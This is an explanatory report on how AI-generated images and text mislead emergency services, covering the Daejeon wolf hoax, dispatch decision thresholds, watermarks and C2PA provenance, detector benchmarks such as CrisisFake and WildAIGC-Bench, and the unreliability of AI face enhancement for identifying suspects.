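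The "Cat in the Hat" images of August 2026 alarmed many people, but police seem to have sent out far fewer officers in response. The images showed the children's book character, life-sized, lurking outside homes at night, often on a street that local people would recognize. OECD's *Irish Police Debunk AI-Generated 'Cat in the Hat' Hoax* (2026) says that police confirmed the pictures from Wexford and elsewhere were AI-generated and that nothing had happened. The local alert service Cork Safety Alerts reached the same conclusion in its *Fact Check* (2026), which found no verified report anywhere in Ireland of someone in the costume approaching people, homes or schools.

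By September the trend had reached the United States, where schools and police across the country issued warnings (Braun-Silva, 2026, *What to know about the viral 'Cat in the Hat' trend*). Police in Holbrook, Arizona, looked into references to the trend at local schools and found no credible threat, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Creepy 'Cat in the Hat' AI trend reaches Arizona schools* (2026). That investigation took up some police time, but the reports otherwise mostly describe worry and official reassurance.

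A dispatcher should not dismiss every call about the trend's character, because a caller who reports someone in a striped hat trying a back door may have seen a real person. Fox 5 DC's *Viral Cat in the Hat AI trend sparks safety warnings for schools* (2026) notes that the posts included real people in costume as well as AI images and edited video. Some posts also invited users to meet the character.

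### The wolf in Daejeon

The clearest account of an AI image redirecting an emergency operation comes from South Korea. On April 8, 2026, a two-year-old wolf named Neukgu dug under a fence at O-World, a zoo in Daejeon. Within hours, people were sharing an AI-generated picture of a light-brown wolf trotting through an intersection near the zoo.

Police allege that a 40-year-old man used ChatGPT to add the wolf to a photograph of a Daejeon street and posted the result in a company group chat, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incidente 1484*. It isn't clear how the picture reached the searchers. Koh and Kwon write in their BBC report, *South Korea police arrest man for posting AI photo of runaway wolf*, that the authorities did not specify whether he had sent it to them or simply shared it online. If a colleague passed it on in good faith, the city was in the same position as the police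 in Fountain, who received a false picture from an honest informant.

The city government believed the picture. Asia Business Daily's *"I Did It for Fun"... Man in His 40s Arrested* reports that the city sent residents an emergency text saying the wolf had left toward the O-World intersection. City officials then used the picture in a briefing, and the fire department used it in its announcements. Search teams hurried from the hills near the zoo to Sajung-dong, a neighborhood in the city. The news agency AFP also distributed the picture and later withdrew it. Someone who had seen it from the city, the fire department and AFP might have felt sure it was real, although all three were relying on the same file. The Boston police had seemed to confirm Sunil Tripathi's name in much the same way.

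The authorities had changed their minds about the picture by the time they caught the wolf on April 17. AFP's *Escaped wolf recaptured* (2026) called it a "government gaffe" that day. Police found a suspect by comparing the picture with security camera footage from around the zoo, then checked his use of AI programs and his upload records. They arrested him on April 23 for obstructing official duties by deception. He admitted it and said he had done it for fun. The offense carries up to five years in prison or a fine of up to 10 million won (about $6,700).

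Police said the picture had "delayed the capture of the wolf by as many as nine days," according to AFP's *South Korea arrests man for spreading AI-generated image of escaped wolf* (2026). The wolf was free for only nine days, so the picture could have caused that much delay only if searchers would otherwise have caught him on the day he escaped. That is possible but seems unlikely. Hundreds of firefighters, police officers and troops were searching with drones and thermal cameras, and there were several later sightings. RTÉ's *Wolf recaptured nine days after escape from South Korean zoo* reports that the wolf evaded earlier attempts to capture him. Searchers caught him with a tranquilizer gun after someone spotted him about 4 kilometers from the zoo. These reports document the diversion well, but they don't say how many hours the crews spent in Sajung-dong, and the police had an obvious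 interest in reporting a long delay.

The footage that led police to the suspect might also have prevented the mistake. If a camera covered the intersection, someone could have checked the recording for a wolf before the whole search moved. But the searchers may not have been able to get the recording quickly enough on the first afternoon, and they had good reason to hurry, because a wolf on a city street is more urgent than one in the hills.

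### False scenes in storms and wildfires

Much larger disasters have produced many more fake pictures, but less evidence that crews were sent out because of them. After Hurricane Helene flooded parts of the southeastern United States in 2024, many people shared an AI-generated picture of a crying girl in a boat with a puppy. During the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, fake pictures showed the Hollywood sign burning. As Hurricane Melissa approached Jamaica in October 2025, AI-generated videos showed sharks in a hotel pool, a new version of the shark hoaxes from Hurricane Sandy. These fakes, like the wildfire pictures in British Columbia in 2025, are evidence of confusion, but they don't establish that any fire engine or rescue boat went to the wrong place. A busy agency might easily have failed to record such a trip.

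Part of the reason may be that most of these pictures gave responders nothing to act on. The picture of the girl in the boat gave no location, so there was nowhere to send a rescuer even if people believed it. The Hollywood sign has a known location, but much of Los Angeles can see it and could check the picture for themselves. The Daejeon picture was far less dramatic than either, but it showed a recognizable intersection, a danger that everyone already knew was real, and a reason to act immediately. The homeless man pictures had the same features, with the caller's own address as the location.

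Officers in Newark, New Jersey, searched for monkeys that people had reported loose in the city and found none. Cork Safety Alerts quotes the city's public safety director as saying that any photos or videos of the incident were "likely AI-generated." But a fake picture may not have started the search, because somebody could have made the pictures after the rumor began.

A fake image of a wildfire could be more dangerous than one of a monkey. A picture of flames beside a named road could prompt residents to report a fire that they sincerely believe someone has seen. An agency can guard against this fairly easily by asking each caller whether they can see the fire themselves or have only seen a picture of it. The same question would have helped in Fountain. Officers would still have had to respond, but they would have set out knowing that nobody had yet seen an intruder except on a phone.

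### When a doubtful report is worth a response

APCO International's rule of sending crews when in doubt can sound like a refusal to think about hoaxes, but simple arithmetic supports it.

Suppose that sending a crew costs 1 unit, counting the officers' time, the risk of driving fast and the chance that somebody else has to wait. Suppose also that missing a real shooting costs 200. Both numbers are invented. If *p* is the chance that the report is real, then staying away costs 200 × *p* on average, while sending a crew costs 1. Sending is the better choice whenever

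*p* > cost of responding ÷ cost of missing a real event = 1 ÷ 200 = 0.5 percent.

So the dispatcher should send a crew even if 99 out of 100 such reports are false. Staying away is the better choice only if more than 199 out of 200 are false.

Warning signs seldom push a report below a threshold that low. If one in five calls of some kind is real, the odds that a given call is real are 1 to 4. The call-taker then notices a sign that is 20 times as common in hoaxes as in genuine calls. That is very strong evidence, likely stronger than a flat voice or a mispronounced street. The odds fall to 1 to 80, about a 1.2 percent chance, and the crew should still go. A second sign of the same strength would lower the odds to 1 to 1,600 and justify staying away, but only if it were independent of the first. Sounding calm and sounding scripted, for instance, are nearly the same observation. The FBI likewise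 tells readers to consider its indicators in context and not individually.

The threshold depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Ignoring a report that someone in a cat costume is standing on a corner might do 5 units of harm at worst, so the threshold is 20 percent and a dispatcher could reasonably wait for a second caller. If a center has one crew left and another emergency is likely, sending that crew might do 4 units of harm instead of 1, and the threshold for a shooting rises to 2 percent. In Daejeon, texting residents and sending two officers to the intersection would have taken few resources, so even a doubtful picture justified both. Moving the whole search out of the hills took far more resources and needed better evidence, but the city seems to have treated these as one decision.

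Responding to nearly every call rewards swatters by guaranteeing them the armed police they want, and a calculation about one call at a time leaves this out. But a center could discourage them by not sending police only if it could reliably tell their calls from real ones, and if it could do that, it wouldn't need the deterrent. A better way to foil the hoax is to change what the police do when they arrive.

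### How crews should approach

Officers sent to a house don't have to break down the door. They can stop a short distance away, watch the house, phone the people inside and ask them to come out. This is slower, which could be terrible if the report is true, but much safer for the family if it is false. To include both effects in the calculation, suppose, again with invented numbers, that a cautious approach adds 20 units of harm when the emergency is real, because help arrives later. Suppose also that forcing entry at once adds 5 units when the report is false, because officers might hurt someone innocent or a frightened resident might hurt an officer.

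| Chance the report is real | Stay away | Send, approach cautiously | Send, force entry at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | **0.4** | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| 1% | 2.0 | **1.2** | 6.0 |
| 10% | 20.0 | **3.0** | 5.5 |
| 50% | 100.0 | 11.0 | **3.5** |

The table shows the average loss from each choice, with the lowest in bold. Staying away is best only when the chance that the call is genuine is below about 0.6 percent, and immediate entry is best above 20 percent. Between those figures, where most doubtful calls probably fall, officers should go but approach cautiously. If a failed call-back and a suspicious location reduce the dispatcher's confidence from 50 percent to 5 percent, officers should still go, but they should no longer break the door down.

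This depends heavily on how much harm delay would cause. In a school shooting, more people may die with every minute police wait outside. If delay adds 100 units of harm instead of 20, immediate entry becomes the best choice whenever the chance that the shooting is real is above about 5 percent. Police therefore have good reason to enter a school quickly on evidence that would justify only a careful approach to a house. They can also learn more about what is happening at a school on the way, because many people there can answer a phone.

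For any of this to work, dispatchers have to tell officers about their doubts. "Man with a gun, caller still on the line" and "man with a gun, one caller, number does not call back, neighbors hear nothing" may describe the same call, but they prepare officers for different things. The dispatcher should pass on the facts and not just a label such as "possible hoax," because officers can't judge from the label alone how strong the doubt is, and they may relax when they shouldn't.

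### What it costs to disbelieve a genuine caller

In 2006, a five-year-old boy in Detroit called 911 and said that his mother had passed out. The operator thought he was playing with the phone. He called again about three hours later, and when police eventually came, his mother was dead. The operator knew from experience that children make prank calls, and generative AI will give call-takers many more reasons to doubt callers.

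That suspicion can seem more successful than it is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2 percent of 1,000 doubtful calls are real. A center that ignores them all saves 1,000 trips and is right about 980 of the calls. It also misses 20 real emergencies. At 200 units each, those misses are a loss of 4,000 units, compared with the 1,000 saved. The staff may not notice the misses for some time, because an ignored caller may be unable to complain, whereas officers discover a wasted trip within minutes.

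The mistakes would also affect some callers more than others. People in shock can sound calm. A visitor may mispronounce the street name, and someone with limited English may answer the same question differently the second time. Some people who cannot speak call using a speech synthesizer. Deaf callers have long used relay services, in which an operator passes messages between the caller and the person being called, and Connecticut Public reported in 2013 that swatters who used these services were hard to trace. A center that refused relay calls or hung up on synthetic voices would stop some hoaxes, but it would also cut off disabled people who may have no other way to call.

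## Checking whether an image, recording or message is genuine

A call-taker has to decide within a minute or two, but a duty officer in an emergency operations center who receives a video of a collapsed bridge often has five or ten minutes to check it. If someone may be in immediate danger, crews should set out first and the officer should check the video while they drive. Otherwise, a sensible order is to find the original poster, search for earlier copies, check that the place, weather and time are consistent, contact someone on the ground, and read any provenance marks, which are signed metadata or invisible watermarks recording how a file was made. The last step is to run a detector, which is software that estimates whether AI made a piece of media or text.

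Detectors come last partly because they don't answer the officer's main question, which is whether the bridge fell down.

### "Made by AI" does not mean "false"

In the summer of 2025, police in Westbrook, Maine, posted a photograph of drugs they had seized. Viewers noticed gibberish on the packaging and accused the department of using AI. Latin Times' *Maine Police Insist AI Photo of Drugs Seized in Bust* reports that the department first insisted the picture was authentic, then admitted that AI had altered it. Police initially blamed "a Photoshop app," but the Miami Herald reports that the software was ChatGPT. The seizure was real, but the picture was not a reliable record of what the packages looked like. *Vancouver police explain 'made with AI' image of seized drugs, cash* (Steacy, 2026) reports that in June 2026, police in Vancouver posted a picture of seized drugs and cash labelled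 "made with AI" and later replaced it.

People can also believe a false claim when no AI is involved. After the Boston Marathon bombing, people attached a genuine newspaper photograph to a false story about a marriage proposal, and even the best detector would have found nothing wrong with the photograph. Detecting AI use in a written message also doesn't show whether the message is true, because a person can type a false rumor unaided, while someone trapped in a flooded house may ask a chatbot to correct a plea for help.

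### Checks that need only a phone and a browser

The officer should start by questioning whoever first posted the file. The person who sent it to the agency may only have forwarded it, so the officer may need to follow the reposts back to the earliest account. The officer can ask where the photographer was standing, when they took the picture, and whether they can send the file straight from their phone. A real witness should be able to answer easily, and the file from the phone may still contain metadata that social media sites remove. In Daejeon, asking each person who shared the wolf picture where it came from might have led officers to the man who made it.

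A hoaxer can prepare good answers to questions and generate a second view of the same scene, so neither proves that a report is true. A lack of reply doesn't mean the report is false, since someone on a roof may have a dead battery.

A reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture, takes less than a minute. If it finds a copy from last year, the picture cannot show today's flood. If it finds nothing, the officer has learned very little, because a newly generated fake has no earlier copies. The search is more useful for edited photographs, since it may find the original.

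News coverage and official photographs can help in the same way once they exist. In August 2026, PolitiFact (2026) checked a viral picture that supposedly showed the suspect in a shooting at an In-N-Out restaurant in Idaho holding a weapon. It found no credible news article that included the picture. It also found that the face did not match a college photograph that ABC News had published and a law enforcement source had confirmed. The mismatch was much stronger evidence than the lack of news coverage, but an officer would not have had either finding ten minutes after the shooting.

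Next, the officer can compare the scene with what is known about the place, weather and time. Street-level maps show whether the signs and rooflines are right, weather radar shows whether it was raining, and the shadows should fit the hour. A clear mismatch is strong evidence that a picture is old, misplaced or invented, but a match is weaker evidence that it is genuine, since the wolf picture also showed a real street. Wu and colleagues advise checking separately whether the background is accurate and whether the event happened. Maps also need some care. According to the same review, Google withdrew an image generator from Google Earth in 2026 after misleading reconstructions spread from its mapping interface.

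Checking the weather in an image may now be a better test of whether it is genuine than checking the location. If a hoaxer edits an old photograph of the right street, the location will already be correct, but the hoaxer has to remember to match the weather on the day of the supposed incident.

The strongest of these checks is to contact someone who can see the place and has not relied on the same file, such as a crew two streets away, a shopkeeper across the road or whoever is watching a traffic camera. The officer should ask what the person can see for themselves, as with callers who report a wildfire. A good second source can establish that the event happened, which none of the other checks can do. The person may take several minutes to answer, so the officer should make this call early and do the other checks while waiting. In a large disaster, though, the phones may be down and nobody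 may be able to reach the spot, so a lack of confirmation doesn't mean the report is false.

The same steps work for recordings and messages with small changes. For a clip of a fire chief ordering an evacuation, the second source is the chief, whom the agency can call on a number it already had. For a text asking for rescue from a flood, the officer can check that the address exists and that the nearby river is high, then call the sender.

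### How provenance marks work

C2PA is a technical standard for attaching signed metadata to files. A camera or AI tool that follows the standard adds a list of statements to each file, including what created it and what edits followed. The tool also calculates a short code from the file's contents, then signs the statements and the code with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm who signed them. If someone has since altered the file without adding a new signed entry, the code no longer matches.

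A valid signature is good evidence of where a file came from, but it does not show that the event happened, since a camera will sign a photograph of a staged scene too. The metadata is also easy to lose because it is stored alongside the picture in the file. Taking a screenshot, converting the picture to another format or uploading it to a social media site can remove the metadata.

An invisible watermark is part of the picture itself. Google DeepMind's SynthID makes changes throughout a picture that people cannot see but a matching detector can recognize. It also works on audio and video. OpenAI has adopted SynthID for its own pictures. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (Ali, 2026) tested OpenAI's checking tool on 200 pictures that people had made with GPT-Image-2 and posted on X in late April 2026, and on 200 genuine photographs.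 None of the AI pictures still had its C2PA metadata, because X removes it. The tool found the watermark in 36 of the AI pictures and in none of the genuine photographs.

Only 36 of the 200 AI-generated pictures, or 18 percent, had a watermark, but timing explains most of the failures. None of the 145 pictures posted before April 25 had one, probably because OpenAI had not yet started adding them. Of the 55 posted from that day on, 36 did, or about 65 percent. The other 19 may have been made before OpenAI began adding watermarks, or editing may have destroyed the mark. None of the 200 genuine photographs caused a false alarm, which is encouraging, but with so few photographs the true rate could still be as high as 1.8 percent.

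Cropping can remove a watermark too. Meta uses a watermark called Content Seal. Reuters, in a report carried by GDN Online, tested Meta's checking tool on 40 pictures made with the company's image generator. The tool recognized all 40 originals but missed 55 percent of them after Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their original size. Computer scientist Siwei Lyu, who had not evaluated Meta's tool, explains in the University at Buffalo's *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped AI images* (2026) that resizing, heavy compression and editing can also weaken watermarks, depending on their design. EBU Spotlight (2026), a verification service run by European broadcasters, found that Google's tool failed on a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI picture.

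No single tool reads every mark. EBU Spotlight reports that the tools from Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok's owner ByteDance each look for marks from their own company's products. The tools are built to check files, so a call-taker can't use one directly on a live phone call, and OpenAI's accepts pictures and audio but not video. Images made with a downloaded model on someone's own computer may carry no mark. Social media sites could save officers some of this work by showing the marks to users, but IPTC (2026), a news technology body, reports that an audit in March 2026 found significant gaps in the sites' labels.

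An officer therefore learns much more from finding a mark than from not finding one. Suppose half of all AI pictures still have a readable mark (an invented figure), and an officer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI made a particular picture. Finding no mark lowers that chance only to 33 percent.

### Two police officers and a watermark

On August 22, 2026, a car travelling the wrong way along a road near Middlesbrough, in northern England, hit a police vehicle and killed two officers, Tom Clough and Matthew Blades. People soon shared tributes on social media with a graphic that appeared to show portraits of them. *Fake portraits of police officers killed in crash shared online*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports that the graphic contained a SynthID watermark, which showed that OpenAI's tools had generated it. The watermark settled a question that people might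 otherwise have argued about for hours based on visual details such as ears and collars.

The watermark could not show whether the faces were the officers' own, because a mourner might have asked ChatGPT to arrange a tribute around two real photographs. Full Fact settled the question by comparing the portraits with pictures that Cleveland Police had released. The force also confirmed that the portraits were AI-generated and did not show its officers. Before the official pictures came out, the watermark was a reason for viewers to be careful, but they would still have needed to call the police to check the faces.

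### A joke that reached the newspaper

In late June 2026, police in Spokane, Washington, arrested a man accused of slamming a dachshund into the ground during a family dispute. The department's press officer first announced that the dog had died, then corrected this to say that it was seriously injured (Strassenberg, 2026, *Domestic Disturbance Call Results in Serious Injury to Dog*). Detectives had meanwhile made an AI image, as a joke, of a real undercover officer holding the injured dog. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1597* (2026), a supervisor mistook it for a real photograph, and the department released it to the news media. Either the image had no watermark or the police did not look for one. The city's newspaper published a cropped version before the department disclosed that the scene was invented and began reviewing how it verifies pictures.

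The supervisor had little reason to be suspicious. The picture came from colleagues, showed a real officer and fitted a correction that was true. A search for earlier copies would have found nothing, and the picture showed no street or weather to check. But the first step, asking the detectives who took the picture and when, would probably have worked, because they would presumably have admitted to the joke.

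Reporters would normally treat a picture from the police as already checked. The Spokesman-Review's later report, *AI-generated images fool Spokane city officials twice in six days* (2026), describes a second mistake, involving an AI-generated public event flyer that plagiarized an artist's work. These mistakes suggest that agencies should check material from their own staff as well as from the public.

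### How well people can tell

Most people would do no better than the supervisor if they had only the picture. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, asked 165 volunteers to sort real photographs from AI pictures made with Midjourney. They were right 54 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing, and improved little with repeated attempts. Pavão chose difficult pictures, so people would probably do better with a random sample of AI images, but hoaxers can also choose their most convincing pictures.

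Voices may be even harder to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which people mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80 percent of the time. The report also notes that fakes combining video, sound and text seem easier to spot than text or sound alone. That would put call-takers at a disadvantage, because they have only sound.

Training can help people tell real pictures from AI-generated ones. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) describes an experiment in which US government intelligence analysts judged pictures before and after a 30-minute lesson. Their judgment improved after an expert showed them patterns in seven real pictures and 50 AI-generated ones. This result is useful because earlier training had taught people to spot more fakes without making them any better at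 recognizing real pictures. The experiment took place in 2024, and image generators have improved a great deal since then, so an agency that trains its staff this way would have to keep replacing the examples.

### How well image detectors work

Researchers usually test detectors on pictures generated for the purpose. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead tested 24 systems on 600 AI-generated or edited pictures that had circulated in public, many of them as evidence for claims about news events, and on 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects.

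| Type of system | AI pictures caught (average) | Genuine photographs wrongly flagged (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten specialized image detectors | 28% | 12% |
| Six AI models adapted for forensic work | 39% | 18% |
| Eight general-purpose AI models | 52% | 6% |

The best system overall, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 60 percent of fakes and wrongly flagged 1.6 percent of genuine items. One specialized detector averaged 95 percent accuracy across eight older tests but only 61 percent in this test, so agencies should not rely on advertised accuracy figures.

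The general-purpose models could use facts that may not be known early in an emergency. One of them, Kimi K3, recognized a fake picture of the Hollywood sign burning partly from the fact that the sign had survived the fire. Captions and other text around the picture also helped. When Yu and colleagues cropped 126 posts down to the picture alone, the share that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caught fell from 62 percent to 34 percent. Most of the specialized detectors improved after cropping, so an officer should give them only the picture, but give a general-purpose model the whole post.

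Small edits were particularly hard to catch. In one case from China, somebody used AI to remove two parked vehicles from a photograph, then submitted it as proof that a fire hazard had been cleared. Most detectors miss edits of this kind, which leave nearly all of the picture genuine. A fire inspector could have caught this one by visiting the site.

Detectors also become outdated. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tested six systems on 10,866 AI-generated images from 2023 to 2025 and on genuine images from the same years. The systems caught a smaller share of the newer AI images, while false alarms stayed roughly steady. Picture quality matters too, because witnesses' pictures are often dark, blurred and forwarded many times. *Déjà VAE* (2026) shows that a widely used test overstates how well detectors do on pictures found online, so it measures false alarms on degraded genuine photographs.

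Requiring two detectors to agree can greatly reduce false alarms. Ali combined four detectors with OpenAI's watermark checker. When a flag from any one of the five was enough, the combination caught 98 percent of the AI pictures but also flagged 28 percent of the genuine photographs. When two flags were required, it caught 91.5 percent of the AI pictures and flagged only 2 percent of the genuine photographs. Ali's pictures were easier to classify than those in Yu and colleagues' collection, because all the AI pictures came from one generator and the genuine photographs were at least twelve years old. Requiring agreement doesn't help with fakes that nearly all detectors miss. In Yu and colleagues' collection, 37 percent of the AI pictures were each classified as real by at least three-quarters of the systems.

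### CrisisFake: can software recognize an AI-written disaster post?

Text gives detectors much less to work with. Zhou and Zhan (2026), in *CrisisFake*, started with 3,000 real posts about nine disasters between 2012 and 2017 and prepared four versions of each:

- the original post, as a person wrote it;
- the same post after an AI model had corrected only its spelling, grammar and punctuation;
- a new post that AI wrote from a list of the facts in the original;
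- the AI post again, with a short expression of fear, sadness, anger or hope.

For example, one person wrote that the number of earthquake victims in Mexico "has grown up to 319." The corrected version removed "up." The AI version reported that at least 319 people had died, according to officials, and the emotional version added "A worrying development" at the start. The first two versions count as human and the last two as AI, for a total of 6,000 human texts and 6,000 AI texts.

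Zhou and Zhan tested four kinds of detector. OSM-Det is trained on social media posts. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars use language models to measure how predictable the wording is, since AI text tends to be more predictable than human text. The fourth method asks a language model whether a person or an AI wrote the post. The last three methods can use different language models, and the researchers tried 14 combinations of method and model.

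The main measure was the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen AI post higher than a randomly chosen human post. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The 14 combinations scored between 0.402 and 0.517, and OSM-Det scored 0.521. Twelve of these 15 detectors scored below 0.5, so they tended to rate human posts as more machine-like than AI posts.

At its normal setting, OSM-Det flagged 39.0 percent of the AI posts and 37.8 percent of the human ones. Zhou and Zhan then used 6,000 posts about other disasters to choose stricter settings meant to flag no more than 5 percent of human posts. At those settings, the best of the 14 combinations caught 3.6 percent of the AI posts and wrongly flagged 5.5 percent of the human ones, while OSM-Det caught 10.4 percent and wrongly flagged 6.7 percent. Looser settings were no better. One combination caught 99.7 percent of the AI posts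 but also flagged 99.8 percent of the human ones.

Retraining the last stage of OSM-Det on disaster posts raised its score to 0.817, and at the strict setting it caught 28.1 percent of AI posts with 1.7 percent false alarms. But Zhou and Zhan suspected that it had learned accidental features of their collection. Their cleaning had left a stray "RT," the old marker for a retweet, in 10.8 percent of the AI posts and in none of the human ones. A simple program that looked only at length and a few features like this one scored 0.784 at telling the original posts from the plain AI versions. The retrained detector scored 0.733 on the same task, and 0.594 after the researchers removed those features. A vendor that relied on the 0.817 score could therefore sell a detector that might fail in the next disaster.

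Light AI corrections barely changed the scores of human posts, and even the retrained detector could not tell the corrected posts from the originals (it scored 0.504). AI left just over half of these posts unchanged, so the average understates its effect on the rest. Even so, the effect was small. One version of Fast-DetectGPT, for instance, flagged 1.9 percent of human posts before correction and 2.5 percent after. Using AI to fix spelling therefore seems to add little risk of being flagged. The experiment did not test translation, which changes far more of the wording and which many people in a disaster may need.

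Adding emotion often made AI-generated posts harder for detectors to catch. One detector's catch rate fell from 3.0 percent to 1.1 percent, although the facts in the posts were the same. This is a weakness in a tool that would screen pleas for help, which are often emotional.

All the AI posts came from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that is old by current standards, and averaged only 13 to 17 words. Detectors might do better with a long witness statement. But monitoring staff mostly read short posts, and there is little reason to expect newer models to write short posts that are easier to detect.

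### What happens when a detector screens 10,000 posts

An agency that used even a much better detector to discard posts would lose some genuine ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agency receives 10,000 posts during a flood and 500 of them are synthetic. Its detector catches 90 percent of the synthetic posts and wrongly flags 5 percent of the genuine ones, so it flags 450 synthetic posts and 475 genuine ones. More than half of the flagged posts are genuine, and some of them may be calls for rescue.

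This happens because genuine posts are so much more common that a small share of them outnumbers a large share of the synthetic ones. If only 100 of the 10,000 posts were synthetic, the same detector would flag 90 of them and 495 genuine posts, so about 85 percent of the flagged posts would be genuine.

The table applies some of the measured rates to the same imaginary 10,000 posts, with 500 synthetic ones.

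| Detector | Synthetic posts flagged | Genuine posts flagged | Share of flagged posts that are synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented detector | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| OSM-Det on text, normal setting | 195 | 3,591 | 5% |
| Average specialized detector on pictures | 138 | 1,102 | 11% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash on pictures | 300 | 149 | 67% |

Because only 5 percent of the posts are synthetic, a flag from OSM-Det gives the officer almost no information about whether a post is synthetic. A flag from Gemini 3.8 Flash is useful, but Gemini would miss 200 of the synthetic posts, and about one in three of its flags would be wrong.

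An agency could have staff check the flagged posts instead of discarding them. At two minutes each, checking the hypothetical detector's 925 flagged posts would take about 31 hours, and a family stranded on a roof could be last in the queue. Sorting the posts by what they ask for would be safer. If a post gives an address and says people are trapped, someone should call the sender whether or not the detector flagged it. Staff can reasonably leave a flagged post that asks for nothing, such as a picture of a flooded shopping street, until they have time to find out who took the picture.

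## Asking the public to identify a suspect, and why AI "enhancement" shows the wrong face

An emergency center checks pictures that other people send in. When police ask the public to identify a suspect, they publish a genuine picture, and other people make false versions of it.

The genuine picture is usually poor, often because it comes from a security camera that covers a whole room or street. Viewers who want to see the face better can get a sharper one from a chatbot in seconds. This is called AI enhancement. A generative model sharpens or completes a poor picture by adding plausible detail that the camera never recorded.

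### A bass guitar in Auckland

In September 2026, police in Auckland, New Zealand, posted a photograph of an officer and three music store workers holding a stolen bass guitar recovered after more than three years. The post said it was a Fender worth $4,299, but the bass in the picture had the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand, and one commenter put its value at $600. According to News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026), the store's manager asked the police what had happened and learned that someone had used AI to improve the photo because the bass looked "too blurry" in the original.

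The software could not read a logo that the camera had not captured clearly, so it generated one. Squier was a sensible guess, since the company sells basses of the same shape and there are probably many photographs of them, but it was wrong. Nothing in the finished picture showed which details were guesses. Viewers noticed the error because the post gave a price and some of them knew guitars. Hardly anyone who sees an enhanced picture of a stranger's face can check whether it is accurate.

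A generative model can invent details even when it isn't asked to sharpen an image. The officer in Westbrook, Maine, only asked ChatGPT to add a police badge to a drug photograph, but the result had gibberish on the packaging, according to The Star's *US police say they mistakenly posted AI-generated drug seizure photo on Facebook* (2025). The Vancouver police picture labelled "made with AI" was made to remove the names of the accused, and its replacement was the original photo with the names cropped out, Steacy reports. Cropping was the better choice because it removes part of a picture without adding anything.

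### How a model fills in a face

Many different faces can produce the same blurred picture. Suppose a camera averages two neighboring points on a cheek, with brightnesses of 40 and 60, into one pixel of brightness 50. Brightnesses of 10 and 90, or 50 and 50, would have produced the same pixel, so no calculation can recover the original pair from the average alone.

The same thing happens across the whole face. *IdentiFace* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a research project on generating suspects' faces, imitated very bad security footage by shrinking photographs to 8 by 8 pixels. Enlarging one of these to 512 by 512 pixels means producing 4,096 pixels for each pixel in the small picture.

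A generative model fills the gap with what it learned from its training photographs. In principle, it follows this rule:

*P*(face | picture) ∝ *P*(picture | face) × *P*(face)

The left side is the probability of a particular face, given the poor picture. It is proportional to how well that face would explain the picture, multiplied by how common such faces are in the training data. If two faces explain the picture equally well, but one type is nine times as common in the training data, a model that follows the rule will draw the more common type nine times out of ten. If the suspect has the rarer type, the model will usually draw someone else's face, even though it is working as intended.

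Many image generators work by diffusion, which starts with random noise and removes it in small steps, using the blurred picture as a guide. Different starting noise leads to a different face, so each result is a sample from the faces the model considers likely. Liu and colleagues name this randomness as one of the two basic obstacles to generating a suspect's face, the other being that a vague description or picture fits too many faces.

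A mask hides more than blur does because the camera records nothing of the mouth or chin. The model has to infer them from the visible parts of the face. The eyes and forehead offer some clues about the rest, such as the person's likely age and sex, but many people with similar eyes have different jaws.

Better models will not remove this limit. An analyst told PolitiFact that poor enhancements result partly from models repeating patterns and biases in their training data. That explains some of the waxy skin and garbled lettering, but a model trained on flawless data would still have to guess, and its mistakes would be harder to see.

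Other kinds of processing are much safer. Brightening a dark picture makes recorded differences easier to see, and combining several frames of a video can recover detail that no single frame contains. These methods can also introduce errors, but they work from what the camera recorded. The results tend to be disappointing, which is presumably why people turn to a chatbot.

In one comparison, Liu and colleagues ran the tiny pictures through OSDFace, software designed to restore faces, then had a face recognition system look up the closest match to each result. The match was the right person less than 1 percent of the time with one recognition system and about 4 percent with another, which shows how little a very poor picture preserves. Real appeals generally use better pictures, so the failure rate would be lower, but the restored faces in this comparison would have looked convincing to someone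 who had never met the person.

### Testing AI on masked faces

After people online used AI to "unmask" a federal agent in Minneapolis, Cooper and Farid (2026), of Dartmouth College, tested whether such pictures resemble the person behind the mask. They used three collections of real faces:

- 400 photographs of different people, half women and half men, with 100 each whom earlier researchers had classed as Black, Caucasian, East Asian and South Asian;
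- two photographs each of 100 people, taken in different places, lighting and poses;
- two photographs each of 91 US senators who served between 2019 and 2021, one wearing a medical mask and one an official portrait.

For the first collection, they cropped each face at the bridge of the nose and asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Grok, the chatbot on X, to return the full face. Grok had no interface for automatic image editing, so they entered its pictures by hand and tested only 80 of the 400. For the senators, they asked ChatGPT and Gemini to reconstruct what was under the mask.

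They then used ArcFace, a common face recognition system, to measure how alike the real and generated faces were. ArcFace turns each face into a list of 512 numbers and compares the lists, giving a score from −1 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. Scores for pairs of real photographs serve as the baselines.

| Faces compared | Average similarity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Two real photographs of the same person | 0.71 | 0.08 |
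| Two different people of the same gender and race | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Real face and Gemini's version, lower half removed | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| Real face and Grok's version, lower half removed | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Real face and ChatGPT's version, lower half removed | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Senator's portrait and ChatGPT's unmasked version | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Senator's portrait and Gemini's unmasked version | 0.37 | 0.09 |

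The generated faces resemble the right person much more than a stranger would, which makes sense because the tools had the eyes and forehead to work from. But they resemble that person much less than a second photograph would.

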